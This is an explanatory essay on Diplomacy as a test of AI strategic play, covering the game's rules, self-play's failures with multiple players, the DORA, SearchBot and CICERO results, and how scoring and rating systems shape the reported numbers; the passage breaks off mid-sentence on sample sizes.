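# Diplomacy as a test of whether AI game skill carries over to strategic play against people

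## How Diplomacy is played and why AI researchers use it

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Each player runs one country, or power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The game has no dice. Before every move, the players negotiate in private and then all write down orders, which need not match what they have just promised one another. Researchers have been writing programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s. It interests them because a player cannot get far without other people's cooperation, and those people can refuse it, or promise it and not deliver.

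### The board and the turn

The map has 75 regions of land and sea, and 34 of them are supply centers. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each supply center it owns. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), every power starts with three centers except Russia, which has four, leaving twelve unowned. Once those are taken, a power holds about five on average, as Calhamer (1975) points out in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, and can gain more only by taking them from another power. The first player to reach 18 centers wins outright, which players call a solo.

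Most games end in a draw rather than a solo. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected more than 150,000 games between people, of which 39.9% ended in wins and 60.1% in draws. Everyone still in the game must agree to a draw. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) attributes the number of draws among experienced players to their habit of combining against anyone who gets close to 18 supply centers.

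Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In each, the players talk, secretly write an order for every unit, and reveal the orders together. The official rules allow half an hour of talk before the opening move and fifteen minutes before later ones. Supply centers change hands only after the fall turn, when a unit standing on a center claims it. Players then add or remove units to match the number of centers they hold. Calhamer recommends fall for a surprise attack that can seize a center at once, because the victim has no turn left to take it back before it changes hands.

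Because players reveal their orders at the same time, some positions are pure guesswork. In Calhamer's example, an Italian fleet and a Turkish fleet can each reach Naples and Tunis, two centers that Italy owns. If both fleets move to the same center, neither gets in and Italy loses nothing, but if they move to different centers, Turkey takes one. Turkey will eventually outguess a predictable Italian player, so good play has to include some randomness.

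### One support order

All units have the same strength, and a region can hold only one. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighboring region, or give up its move to support another unit, adding its strength to that unit's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) explains support with a fight over Burgundy, an empty region that borders Paris, Marseilles and Munich. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont, which also borders Marseilles.

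| France orders | Germany orders | Italy orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Burgundy | Munich holds | Piedmont holds | France enters Burgundy |
| Paris to Burgundy | Munich to Burgundy | Piedmont holds | One against one: nobody moves |
| Paris to Burgundy, with support from Marseilles | Munich to Burgundy | Piedmont holds | Two against one: France enters Burgundy |
| Paris to Burgundy, with support from Marseilles | Munich to Burgundy | Piedmont to Marseilles | Italy cuts the support, so one against one again: nobody moves |

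When equal forces meet, the result is a standoff. The Italian attack in the last row helps Germany even if it fails, because a unit under attack from elsewhere cannot support another. Germany could not have stopped France without Italy's order.

France faces the same problem if Germany brings up a second army, in the Ruhr, to support the move from Munich. With two units on each side, the neighbors can block each other for years while everyone else grows. A third player's unit can break the deadlock. An English army in Belgium, for example, could support the French move. The rules allow a unit to support another player's unit, and most of the bargaining in Diplomacy is about getting that support.

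Allies cooperate on the board by giving orders that fit together, as in the sample game in the official rules. In spring 1902 Turkey attacks the Russian fleet in Rumania with a strength of two and fails, because Russia defends with three. In the fall Turkey attacks again with Austria's help. One Austrian army attacks the Russian army in Galicia, cutting its support for Rumania, while another, in Serbia, supports the Turkish attack. Turkey cuts Russia's remaining support itself. The fleet now defends with a strength of one against three, and because it has nowhere to retreat, it is removed from the board. Without Austria's help, Turkey's strength of two would have met a defense of two and failed.

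Betrayal is harder to see. In the Burgundy example, if Italy promises Germany the attack on Marseilles but leaves its army in Piedmont, France moves into Burgundy, and Germany learns of the broken promise when the players read out their orders. But these orders are the same as in the table's third row, where Italy had promised nothing. Counting betrayals therefore requires the conversations as well as the moves. Even then, a player who changed plans after the conversation looks much like one who lied in it.

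Attacks on an ally, which players call stabs, are easier to spot. Capturing a center gives the attacker a unit and takes one from the victim, so a lead of five units to four becomes six to three. Calhamer advises stabbing only when the attack will overwhelm the victim and prevent retaliation. The *Quick Start Rules* (2023) from Renegade Game Studios, the game's current publisher, add that a player who lies constantly ends up without willing allies. Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, mentions competitive players who believe that the best players can win without lying at all.

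Since written and spoken agreements "do not bind" anyone, players look for agreements that enforce themselves. For example, Germany and Russia might both agree to stay out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea. None of these is a supply center, so a player who breaks the pact reveals the betrayal without capturing a center on that move, and the other player still has time to respond. Calhamer notes that such deals tend to last. To make them, a player has to see what the other will want to do next year and arrange the board to suit both sides, a skill that has little to do with charm.

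### Press, no press and the clock

Players call their messages press. In full-press Diplomacy anyone may write privately to anyone else, and in public press every message goes to the whole table. No-press Diplomacy, or gunboat, allows no messages at all. In *help for newbie*, MorganC (2021), a newcomer to an online forum, asked how the game works if nobody can set up an alliance.

In no-press games, players communicate through their orders. A player can leave a neighbor alone, or support a neighbor's unit without being asked, and hope that the neighbor notices. Paquette and colleagues describe stranger signals, which are possible on servers that accept impossible orders. For example, Russia can order its army in St. Petersburg to support an army in Paris moving to London. The order does nothing, since St. Petersburg is nowhere near London, but it suggests to France that it should attack England.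 No-press games therefore still test cooperation, but they leave out explanation, persuasion and explicit promises, which make up most of what people ordinarily mean by negotiation.

Blitz is a fast form of Diplomacy. The league in which CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, played allowed five minutes of negotiation a turn, and its games finished within two hours. Carter's face-to-face game in a café in East Croydon took six hours. Five minutes shared among six other players is enough to propose a move and get an answer, but it leaves less room for detailed plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the paper on CICERO by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, associates such plans with slower formats and names those formats as a harder test for future programs.

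That league played on webDiplomacy, a website where people play Diplomacy against one another. The site also supplied the human games that CICERO learned from. It has recorded 308,405 registered players and 949,156 finished games. It offers all the kinds of press described above, and according to release notes from kestasjk (2009), version 0.91 added anonymous games and turn lengths from five minutes to ten days. The site's rules allow players to lie to one another, but forbid them to play public games with friends, make deals based on anything outside the game, or join a game intending to help or punish someone from the previous one.

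### What chess and poker left out

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Neither player has any reason to tell the other something useful or to believe what the other says. Bakhtin and colleagues write that communication has no value in these games.

Two-player zero-sum games are also unusually well suited to self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. If such a game is finite and balanced, certain self-play methods will, given enough computing power, settle on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This holds even if the program has no information about how people play.

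Self-play keeps working on new games. In October 2026, Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* reported that Ataraxos, a program that learned from 163 million games against itself, beat a four-time world champion at Stratego by 15 games to one, with four draws. Stratego players cannot see what their opponent's pieces are, so self-play can evidently work despite hidden information. Programs have also beaten experts at poker with more than two players, but Anthony and colleagues doubt that this tested alliances much, because players usually fold until two are left and the rules prohibit collusion.

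Diplomacy is also vastly bigger than these games, and its size might be the real difficulty. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, and Anthony and colleagues estimate that a single turn has between 10^21 and 10^64 possible combinations of orders. Chess offers fewer than a hundred legal moves per turn. A smaller version of the game helps separate the effect of size from the effect of having many players. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) uses a variant in which only France and Austria play, on the full map and with the same number of centers needed to win. This removes the other five players but keeps the huge choice of orders.

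Self-play can cope with the size of Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an algorithm with superhuman results in two-player versions of the game did poorly when it played with several people, even though nobody could send messages. It had learned a way of playing that potential human allies did not expect and would not go along with. The game's size alone cannot explain this failure. The program now needed other players to cooperate with it, and games against copies of itself had not taught it what people want.

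More recently, researchers studying language models, the programs behind chatbots, have also valued Diplomacy because it produces a great deal of free conversation and then a result. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, chose it because that combination let them compare how players negotiate with how well they do. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, add that a model has to keep up its plans and relationships over many turns, and that memorized answers will not solve the game. The last point seems right about whole games but too strong about openings, since opening advice like Calhamer's has been on the web for years. A good result also doesn't prove good negotiation, because a player may reach twelve centers by moving units well while negotiating badly.

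### Three questions in the word "transfer"

The main evidence about human opponents comes from CICERO, which in 2022 played forty anonymous games against people and averaged more than double the human players' score. Most newer evidence comes from tournaments in which language models play all seven powers. The question of whether this skill "transfers" can mean three different things, and answering one does not answer the others.

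Carrying over can mean the step from training to live human opponents. A program trains against copies of itself or on records of finished games. Neither can react to it as a live person would, such as by taking offense at a message or deciding halfway through a game year that someone else is a better ally. The failed self-play program shows how badly this step can go. The step is at least easy to test, by having the program play against people and recording its scores.

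A program that does well with one player population, meaning the set of opponents with their habits and conventions, may get different results with another. In *Is it still Diplomacy if there is no press?*, Octavious (2018) was answering a forum player who claimed that Italy and Austria never attack each other at the start of high-level gunboat games. Octavious found the idea alien to Diplomacy. A program that had learned to rely on that truce could be in serious trouble by 1902 against Octavious. Blitz players and café players may differ as much, and so may people who know that one of the seven players is a machine.

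*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes how real foreign policy differs from the game. It has no fixed list of possible moves, and negotiators can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Governments pursue security, legitimacy and survival at home all at once, with no equivalent of the 18 centers that decide a winner in Diplomacy. One could add that people outside the game usually remember how the last deal went, which players are supposed to put aside under webDiplomacy's rules. Pozniak and Sania still see a use for simplified tests of narrow, well-defined tasks, but they object to treating them as a measure of diplomatic judgment as a whole. Direct evidence is also scarce. They screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found twelve that evaluated AI on statecraft, seven of which used stand-ins such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

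## Why playing strength has no single meaning with seven players

Asking whether a program's skill carries over to people assumes that the program has a certain amount of skill, whoever it plays. There is a mathematical case for that assumption in two-player games like Go, but not in Diplomacy. A Diplomacy strategy can do very well against one set of six opponents and terribly against another, even if nobody at either table plays badly.

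### The two-player guarantee

Game theorists call a set of strategies, one for each player, a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal chances for each option. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that, in two-player zero-sum games, playing an equilibrium strategy also ensures that a player will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favor neither side or the players alternate sides.

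Suppose Ana and Ben are both playing equilibrium strategies. By definition, Ben cannot gain by switching to another strategy. Since his gains are exactly Ana's losses, he cannot hurt her by switching either. If the game has several equilibria, they are all worth the same to Ana, and she can play her part of one while Ben plays his part of another. A self-play program therefore only needs to reach one of the equilibria, no matter which.

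A player who aims only to avoid losing can miss easy wins. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random only breaks even against someone who always chooses rock, while choosing paper would win every time. But people make many serious mistakes in complicated games, so a program that merely avoids losing usually wins.

Self-play can work well in France against Austria, the two-player variant of Diplomacy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, a program called DORA started from random moves and learned the variant only by playing itself. It then played 26 games against five leading players of the variant, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, all of whom could practice against it beforehand as much as they liked. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is much harder to play.

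DORA had not reached an equilibrium. The researchers trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA searched harder for moves. So DORA was far better than the best people at this game but still had large weaknesses that they had not found. The guarantee applies only to an equilibrium strategy, and self-play on a game this size gets only partway to one.

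### Three players and 100 points

The proof about Ana and Ben fails when a third player, Cleo, joins the game. Ben might switch to a strategy that gains him nothing but still hurts Ana, because her points can go to Cleo. Ben and Cleo might also switch strategies together and both gain.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have 100 points to divide, and any two of them can pass a division by majority vote. If Ana and Ben agree on 50 each, Cleo can offer Ben 60 and keep 40. Ana can then offer Cleo 50, and so on. Every division gives someone points, and the other two can always vote to take those points and share them, so good play doesn't lead to any particular result.

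In a simpler version, each player secretly writes down the name of one other player instead of bargaining. If two players name each other, they form the majority and take 50 points each, and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, all three get 33⅓. Ana's points depend on the others' choices as follows.

| Ben names | Cleo names | Ana's points if she names Ben | Ana's points if she names Cleo |
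|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 50 | 50 |
| Ana | Ben | 50 | 33⅓ |
| Cleo | Ana | 33⅓ | 50 |
| Cleo | Ben | 0 | 0 |

Ana does best by naming Ben in the second row and Cleo in the third, so no strategy is best against every pair of opponents. If she tosses a coin, she averages about 42 in both rows, less than the right name would have earned. In the last row she gets nothing whatever she does, even if she knows in advance what Ben and Cleo will write, so her score there isn't the result of a mistake.

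The last row is also an equilibrium, since none of the three can gain by changing their choice alone. But so is the outcome in which Ana and Ben name each other, which gives Ana 50 points. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same payoff at every equilibrium. Here, each name Ana could write belongs to some equilibrium, so telling her to play an equilibrium strategy doesn't help her choose.

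*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recounts how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used three-player majority voting to make the same contrast with two-player games. The paper's own version of the game shows that Ben and Cleo need not be plotting against anyone. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the odd one out loses a point and the other two gain half a point each. If the other two are in the habit of picking 1, a newcomer who has learned to pick 0 loses every time, although 0 would have worked just as well if everyone had picked it.

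Ge and colleagues ran self-play on this game. They set the two opponents to pick 1 with 51% probability and 0 otherwise, which makes 1 the better choice. Of 100 self-play runs from scratch, 52% settled on 0. When self-play started from the opponents' own habits, 48% still did. Penalizing it for straying from those habits, an idea that CICERO's planning also uses, lowered the failure rate only to 42%. A program that trained directly against the two opponents settled on 1 every time. Ge and colleagues designed the test to expose self-play's weakness, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary games. But the reason for the failures also applies there: a program playing copies of itself gets no reward for matching anyone else's habits.

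Diplomacy is zero-sum in the sense that the seven players' scores always add up to the same total. But any two-player game, even one in which both can gain, becomes zero-sum if a dummy third player makes up the difference, as Brown and Sandholm mention. Being zero-sum therefore rules out only a gain for the whole table, and two or three players can still do better together at the expense of the rest. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reports that such dilemmas arise often even in randomly generated games, and that a standard way of learning, in which each player repeatedly makes small changes to its strategy that raise its own score, fails to reach reasonable outcomes in them.

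Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker. It learned its basic strategy in eight days of self-play on a single server, using no human games. Brown and Sandholm had no proof that this would work, and they aimed to beat people consistently rather than to find an equilibrium. In the supplement to the CICERO paper, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that it worked because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

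### DORA at a table of seven

Diplomacy offers many such chances, and DORA's results in the seven-player game look very different. The researchers retrained it from scratch, this time on full no-press Diplomacy, and ran games with one copy of a program against six copies of another. Two of the other programs, DipNet and SearchBot, came from earlier research. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot does the same but adds a short search for better moves. The third, HumanDNVI-NPU, started from human games and then improved by self-play. Each figure below is the lone program's average share of the points, so an equal share is 14.3%.

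| Lone program | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start program | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots scored below par, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored almost nothing. Neither agent is simply stronger, because each does badly when the other fills the remaining six seats. DORA beat par among six DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents.

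*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* attributes this to incompatible equilibria. When two allies attack a third player, either one can move while the other supports. Both arrangements work, but the allies' orders have to match exactly, because support for a move that nobody makes achieves nothing. Six DORAs have all learned the same arrangement, and a lone SearchBot has learned a different one, so its orders don't match theirs.

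The best evidence for this comes from a second DORA, which the researchers trained in the same way from a different random starting point. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% among six of the first. Because both learned by the same method, a lack of human data cannot fully explain why they could not work together. DORA would apparently be a poor partner for anyone who had not trained with it.

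Another possible explanation is that six copies of one program play alike, which must put any outsider at a disadvantage, but that doesn't explain how the human-start program scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. DORA may also have needed more training. An earlier version scored 3.5% against six SearchBots, and a modest amount of extra training with a better way of finding new moves raised this to 8.0%, so DORA might eventually have passed par.

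But the human-start program's score against six SearchBots fell with more training, from 36.3% after 50,000 steps to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. This suggests that self-play was not simply adding strength. The researchers got their best results by stopping early and restricting the training games to moves proposed by a model of human play, which slowed the drift away from human habits.

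SearchBot and DipNet are only stand-ins for people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) later entered a DORA agent in 50 games, each against six human opponents. Its average score was 13%, with a standard error of three points. That is about what an average player would score, but far from the superhuman results of the two-player version. DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

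### What a position is worth

In Diplomacy, the value of a single position is ambiguous, as is the overall ranking of programs, because it depends on what the other players do next. In a two-player zero-sum game, every position has one correct value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. In Diplomacy, a power might have two neighbors, neither strong enough to break in alone. Its position may be close to lost if the neighbors can coordinate, but it is quite safe if they can't.

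Bakhtin and colleagues tested this while building CICERO, which uses a value function to help choose its moves. The value function estimates each player's final score from a given position. They trained one value function on the assumption that players choose their orders independently, and another, which CICERO uses, to allow for players who coordinate in private. They also tried two simpler value functions, trained through imitation of human play without further self-play. They tested a player guided by each of the four against two sets of opponents.

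| Value function | Score against six coordinating programs | Score among independent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, independent players | 45 | 17 |
| Imitation, coordinating players | 46 | 15 |
| Self-play, independent players | 47 | 26 |
| Self-play, coordinating players (CICERO) | 55 | 22 |

CICERO's value function outscored one trained for independent opponents by 55 to 47 when opponents coordinated, but lost to it by 22 to 26 when they acted independently. The reported margins of error are about one point on each figure, so neither gap appears to be due to chance. Each value function was more accurate under the conditions it was trained for. A player who expects a joint attack puts effort into guarding against it, and that effort is wasted if the neighbors never coordinate.

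The table leaves some room for a general notion of quality. Both self-play value functions scored higher than both imitation ones against either set of opponents, although the independent one led the better imitation version by only a point in the first column. It seems fair to call a player better if it does better against everyone it might meet. But many pairs of players cannot be ranked this way, including the two that mattered most to CICERO's designers. The opponents in this experiment were also all programs, because testing every version against people was impractical.

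### Strength against a stated population

Specifying the opponents could give strength a single meaning. A program's strength could be its average score when it plays a random power against six opponents drawn at random from a stated population, such as the members of a league. This definition gives each program one number, which anyone can estimate by having it play enough games. Rating systems need a similar definition because a rating comes from results against particular people.

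Ge and colleagues strengthen this reply. They ask when a player can be sure of an equal share of the points, which is par in Diplomacy. No fixed strategy guarantees that against all opponents, even if the opponents all play alike. If they play differently from one another, knowing their strategies in advance may not be enough, as Ana found in the last row of her table. But a player can get an equal share if the opponents share one strategy and change it slowly. The simplest way is to copy them, because players who all play alike must average equal shares. Studying their strategy and finding a better response to it can earn more.

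Real opponents use different strategies, but Ge and colleagues prove that facing random members of a large population is nearly the same, on average, as facing several copies of the population's average strategy. With N people in the population and n players at the table, the difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. For Diplomacy, which has seven players, this limit is 50/N. The difference is therefore negligible in a pool of 100,000 people. In a league of 80, the limit is above 0.6, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, although the real difference could be much smaller.

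The definition is sound, and a program can train for it, but it leaves out most of what people mean by "strong". The human-start program scored 36.3% among SearchBots, which was excellent for that population, but that result didn't predict its 3.2% among DORAs.

The choice of population can also decide the comparison. A SearchBot rebuilt with the same kind of neural network as DORA scored 48.1% against six DipNets, about twice DORA's 22.8%. In the mixed pool of programs that Bakhtin and colleagues assembled for their 2022 no-press paper, a close relative of SearchBot scored 14%, practically level with DORA at 13%. The results differed because the second pool contained fewer players like DipNet, not because either test was done wrong.

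A population of people can also change how it plays. Ge and colleagues argue that a large population won't quickly adapt to a single player, which is reasonable if nobody can tell who that player is. But after earlier no-press games, several people told CICERO's designers that they had tried to work out which player was the program so they could attack it. They often failed. If they had succeeded, the same people would have played differently against the program.

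Finally, a score against a population does not separate what a player did from how the others chose to treat it. Over many games, luck in who allies with whom should average out, but a consistent preference for or against one player will not. Getting others to prefer you is a large part of skill in Diplomacy, and a score ought to reward it. But a program may get the same help without persuading anyone if it happens to open the way the other players usually do.

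## How Diplomacy results are scored and rated

Any average score depends on how each game's result is converted into a number. Solo wins are fairly easy to score. Birsan (2003), in *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems*, points out that every system ranks a win above any other result, and in CICERO's games a solo earned 100% and the other players got nothing. But most games between people end in draws, and Birsan found no consistent way of scoring draws across North American tournaments.

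### One board, three scores

Three rules for scoring draws are common. Draw-size scoring gives every survivor an equal share of the points. Center-count scoring gives each player points in proportion to their share of the 34 supply centers. Sum-of-squares scoring squares each player's center count and divides the result by the sum of all seven players' squares.

Suppose a game ends in a draw with France on 10 centers, Germany on 8, Turkey on 7, Russia on 5 and England on 4, after Austria and Italy have lost all their centers. The squares are 100, 64, 49, 25 and 16, which add up to 254, so France's sum-of-squares score is 100/254.

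| Power | Centers | Draw-size | Center count | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 20% | 29.4% | 39.4% |
| Germany | 8 | 20% | 23.5% | 25.2% |
| Turkey | 7 | 20% | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Russia | 5 | 20% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| England | 4 | 20% | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Austria | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Italy | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the average for the seven powers is 14.3% under all three rules. Russia is above average in the first two columns and well below it in the third.

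Under draw-size scoring, France gains nothing from an eleventh center unless it leads to a solo or eliminates another player. England earns as much as France if it survives to the draw, so the scoring rewards it for defending stubbornly. The scoring also rewards the other four players for eliminating England before the draw, which would raise each player's share from 20% to 25%.

Under center-count scoring, every center is worth 2.9 points, regardless of which player loses it. On webDiplomacy's forum, teccles (2020, *Scoring systems*) proposed this rule for draws, arguing that it gives small powers a reason to survive and that nobody's score changes when centers pass between other players. The drawback of the second property is that if France takes a center from England, Germany loses no points and so has little reason to intervene until a solo looks likely.

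webDiplomacy used to have a version called points per supply center, which the site has abandoned, according to a reply in the forum thread *Scoring systems and what they mean*. In the form that *How exactly does it work?*, an explanation of a webDiplomacy rating system, describes, the rule applied even after a solo. The winner got credit for 18 centers, or 53%, and a runner-up could collect up to 47% for the other 16. Helping someone else to win could pay very well. The proposal by teccles avoids this by giving a solo winner everything.

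Sum-of-squares scoring gives the other players a reason to stop the leader. If France takes a center from England, France rises to 45.1% and Germany drops from 25.2% to 23.9%, even though Germany loses no centers. Taking a center from France would raise Germany to 32.1%, compared with 30.7% for taking one from England. That difference is small, though, and England may be a much easier target.

Small powers do badly under this rule. If Italy had kept one center at England's expense, it would have scored 0.4%. According to the forum post *Moderate scoring systems*, players with one or two centers have almost no incentive to fight on, while strong players fight over centers with no strategic value. The blog post *tournament scoring part 4 supply centre* (2020) praises the clear results but acknowledges that squaring exaggerates small gaps. In this example, France has 25% more centers than Germany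 but 56% more points.

Some tournaments use a compromise. The formula in *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* calculates S² + 4S + 16 for a player with S centers, then divides the result by the total for all seven players. On the same board, France would get 31.1% and England 9.6%. Eliminated players count toward the total but receive only a tenth of a point for each year they lasted.

AI researchers have mostly settled on sum of squares. *DipLLM* (2025), which describes a Diplomacy program built on a language model, still uses it, alongside counts of how often the program won, led, survived or lost all its centers. The choice of scoring system can change a program's result as much as an improvement to the program. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* reports that SearchBot averaged 26.6% over 116 games on webDiplomacy, most of them under draw-size scoring,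 and 30.9% when the same games were rescored by sum of squares. The higher figure slightly overstates SearchBot's strength, because SearchBot had trained for sum of squares, while most of its opponents were playing for a share of the draw and had less reason to contest every center.

A known end date also affects play, because a player can stab an ally on the last turn without fear of retaliation. CICERO's games stopped after 1908. In their no-press tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues instead gave each game a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, and 40% from 1913, which makes a last-turn stab harder to plan.

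### The harness's Game Score

A harness is the software that shows the game to a language model and turns its replies into messages and moves. For theirs, Duffy and colleagues replaced shares of the points with a sum:

Game Score = last year alive + supply centers + early-win bonus

The last year alive is the year a player is eliminated or, for a survivor, 1925, the final year of the test. Only a solo winner gets the bonus, which equals the number of years left before 1925. Duffy and colleagues list average scores between 29.4 and 41.2, which implies that they count years from 1900.

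If the board above were the position in 1925, France would score 25 + 10 = 35, Germany 33, Turkey 32, Russia 30 and England 29. If Austria were eliminated in 1905 and Italy in 1912, they would score 5 and 12. A player who soloed in 1915 with 18 centers would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

This formula mostly rewards staying alive. England has 40% of France's centers but 83% of its score. A solo in 1925 is worth 43 points, only one more than a draw with 17 centers. As written, the formula also credits a survivor for every year to 1925 even if another player has already won, so Germany would lose nothing by letting France solo.

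The models were instructed to control 18 centers and to accept no other result, so they were not playing for this score. A model that took risks to reach 18, as instructed, and was eliminated by 1912 would score far less than one that held four centers until 1925.

An average Game Score is also hard to interpret. A model could average 41 by finishing every game with 16 centers, or by winning half its games in 1921 and finishing the rest with 10 centers. The seven powers' scores don't add up to a fixed total, so there is no fixed baseline for comparison. The average is useful mainly for comparing models that played the same power against the same opponents.

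### Turning results into ratings

An average score takes no account of who was at the table. Ratings try to correct for that. The best known is Elo, which *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes as a simple logistic model designed for chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual result minus the expected one.

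Elo assumes that one number describes a player against everybody, which was not true of DORA and SearchBot.

Bakhtin and colleagues extended Elo to seven players by giving each player a weight of 10^(rating/400) and setting their expected score to their share of the total weight. A player rated 100 against six players rated zero has a weight of 1.78 out of 7.78, so they should average 22.9%. All the ratings were fitted at once, with a mild pull toward zero so that a newcomer could not rank first after one lucky game.

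Ghost-Rating, webDiplomacy's semi-official player ranking, has a simpler scale. Everyone starts at 100. In *How exactly does it work?*, the system's creator takes as an axiom that a player on 120 wins twice as often as one on 60. A player on 120 facing six players on 100 therefore has an expected result of 120/720, or 16.7%. The rating then changes by V × (result − expected result), where V controls how fast ratings move.

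The result used to update a rating comes from a scoring rule, so disagreements about scoring also apply to the ratings. If the seven players on the board above had started with equal ratings, each would have had an expected score of 14.3%. England's draw would then raise its rating by 0.057 × V under draw-size scoring and lower it by 0.080 × V under sum of squares. Ghost-Rating's creator also wanted to discourage people from abandoning games or joining too many at once, and admits that this aim may conflict with accuracy.

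Other hobby ratings also borrow from Elo. Nichols (1998) introduced one called EIDRaS in *A Player Rating System for Diplomacy*. vDiplomacy, another Diplomacy site, has separate formulas for two-player games and larger ones.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for online games, handles many players directly. For each player, it keeps an estimate of skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, so a surprising result moves a newcomer's rating much more than a veteran's. It assumes that performance in each game is skill plus luck that follows a bell curve, and that players finish in order of performance. Elo uses a logistic curve, which is similar in practice according to *Bayesian Skill Rating*, the documentation for the online shooter ET: Legacy.

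TrueSkill's other assumptions fit Diplomacy poorly. It uses only the finishing order, so a lead of 10 centers to 8 counts the same as 17 to 1. It also treats each player's luck as independent of everyone else's, but two allies tend to do well together and their victim badly.

SearchBot's training required ratings to decide which human players it should learn from. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* reports that both Elo and TrueSkill gave less plausible ratings than a method based on pairs. This method splits each game into pairs of players and fits ratings that make the better finisher in each pair more likely to come out ahead. The board above gives 20 such pairs if Austria and Italy count as tied, but these are not 20 independent results, since a single alliance may have decided most of them.

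*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) offers a firmer test. It treats each game as a ballot that ranks the seven players, and uses voting rules to combine the ballots into an overall ranking. On 31,049 games from webDiplomacy, three of these rules predicted held-out games significantly better than Elo did. One counts top-two finishes, another counts top-three finishes, and the third, Copeland's method, compares players two at a time. Borda, a voting rule that awards points for each place, did significantly worse than Elo. The 52,958 players averaged only about four games each, so all the methods had little data per player.

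### Correcting for the power played

Some countries are easier to play than others. In past webDiplomacy games, people averaged 18.2% as Turkey and 11.0% as Austria by sum of squares. SearchBot's 14.6% as Turkey was therefore below the human average for that power, even though it was slightly above an equal one-seventh share.

The simplest correction is to average the results for each power separately and then average those seven figures. This raised SearchBot's overall score only from 26.6% to 26.9%, because its 116 games were already spread fairly evenly across the powers. In their simulated games for CICERO, Bakhtin and colleagues avoided the problem by having the program play each power 40 times.

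A rating can include a correction for the power played. For their no-press tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues added a term for each power to the player's rating and estimated it from the same 200 games. France got +59 and England −43. If all seven players were equally good, France would be expected to get 19.7% and England 10.9%. Turkey got only +27, although it had the highest average in the webDiplomacy records. Evidently, either a power's value also depends on who is playing, or 200 games are too few to measure it.

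Duffy and colleagues always had the model under test play France, to reduce the variation between games. This makes the comparison between models fair, but doesn't show how they would do as Austria. Using only France may not reduce the variation much, because the human averages for the seven powers have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, while one player's results typically vary ten times as much from game to game.

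### How many games are enough

In CICERO's league, the people with the five highest average scores had each played only one game, as had 13 of the 14 people who averaged zero. A single result is weak evidence of skill because a good player can lose everything if two neighbors happen to cooperate.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of games and s is the standard deviation of single-game scores. Bakhtin and colleagues report a standard error of 4 points over 50 games for each of their two best no-press programs, so s was about 4 × √50, or 28 points. SearchBot's standard error of 3.2 points over 116 games implies an s of about 34 points.

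Suppose a program's true average is 20%, which is 5.7 points above par. If s is 28, the standard error after 93 games is 2.9 points. An observed average of 20% would then be 1.96 standard errors above par, just enough to pass the usual 5% significance test. But the observed average would fall below 20% in about half of all 93-game tests, and those tests would miss the program's advantage.

To detect the advantage in four attempts out of five, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

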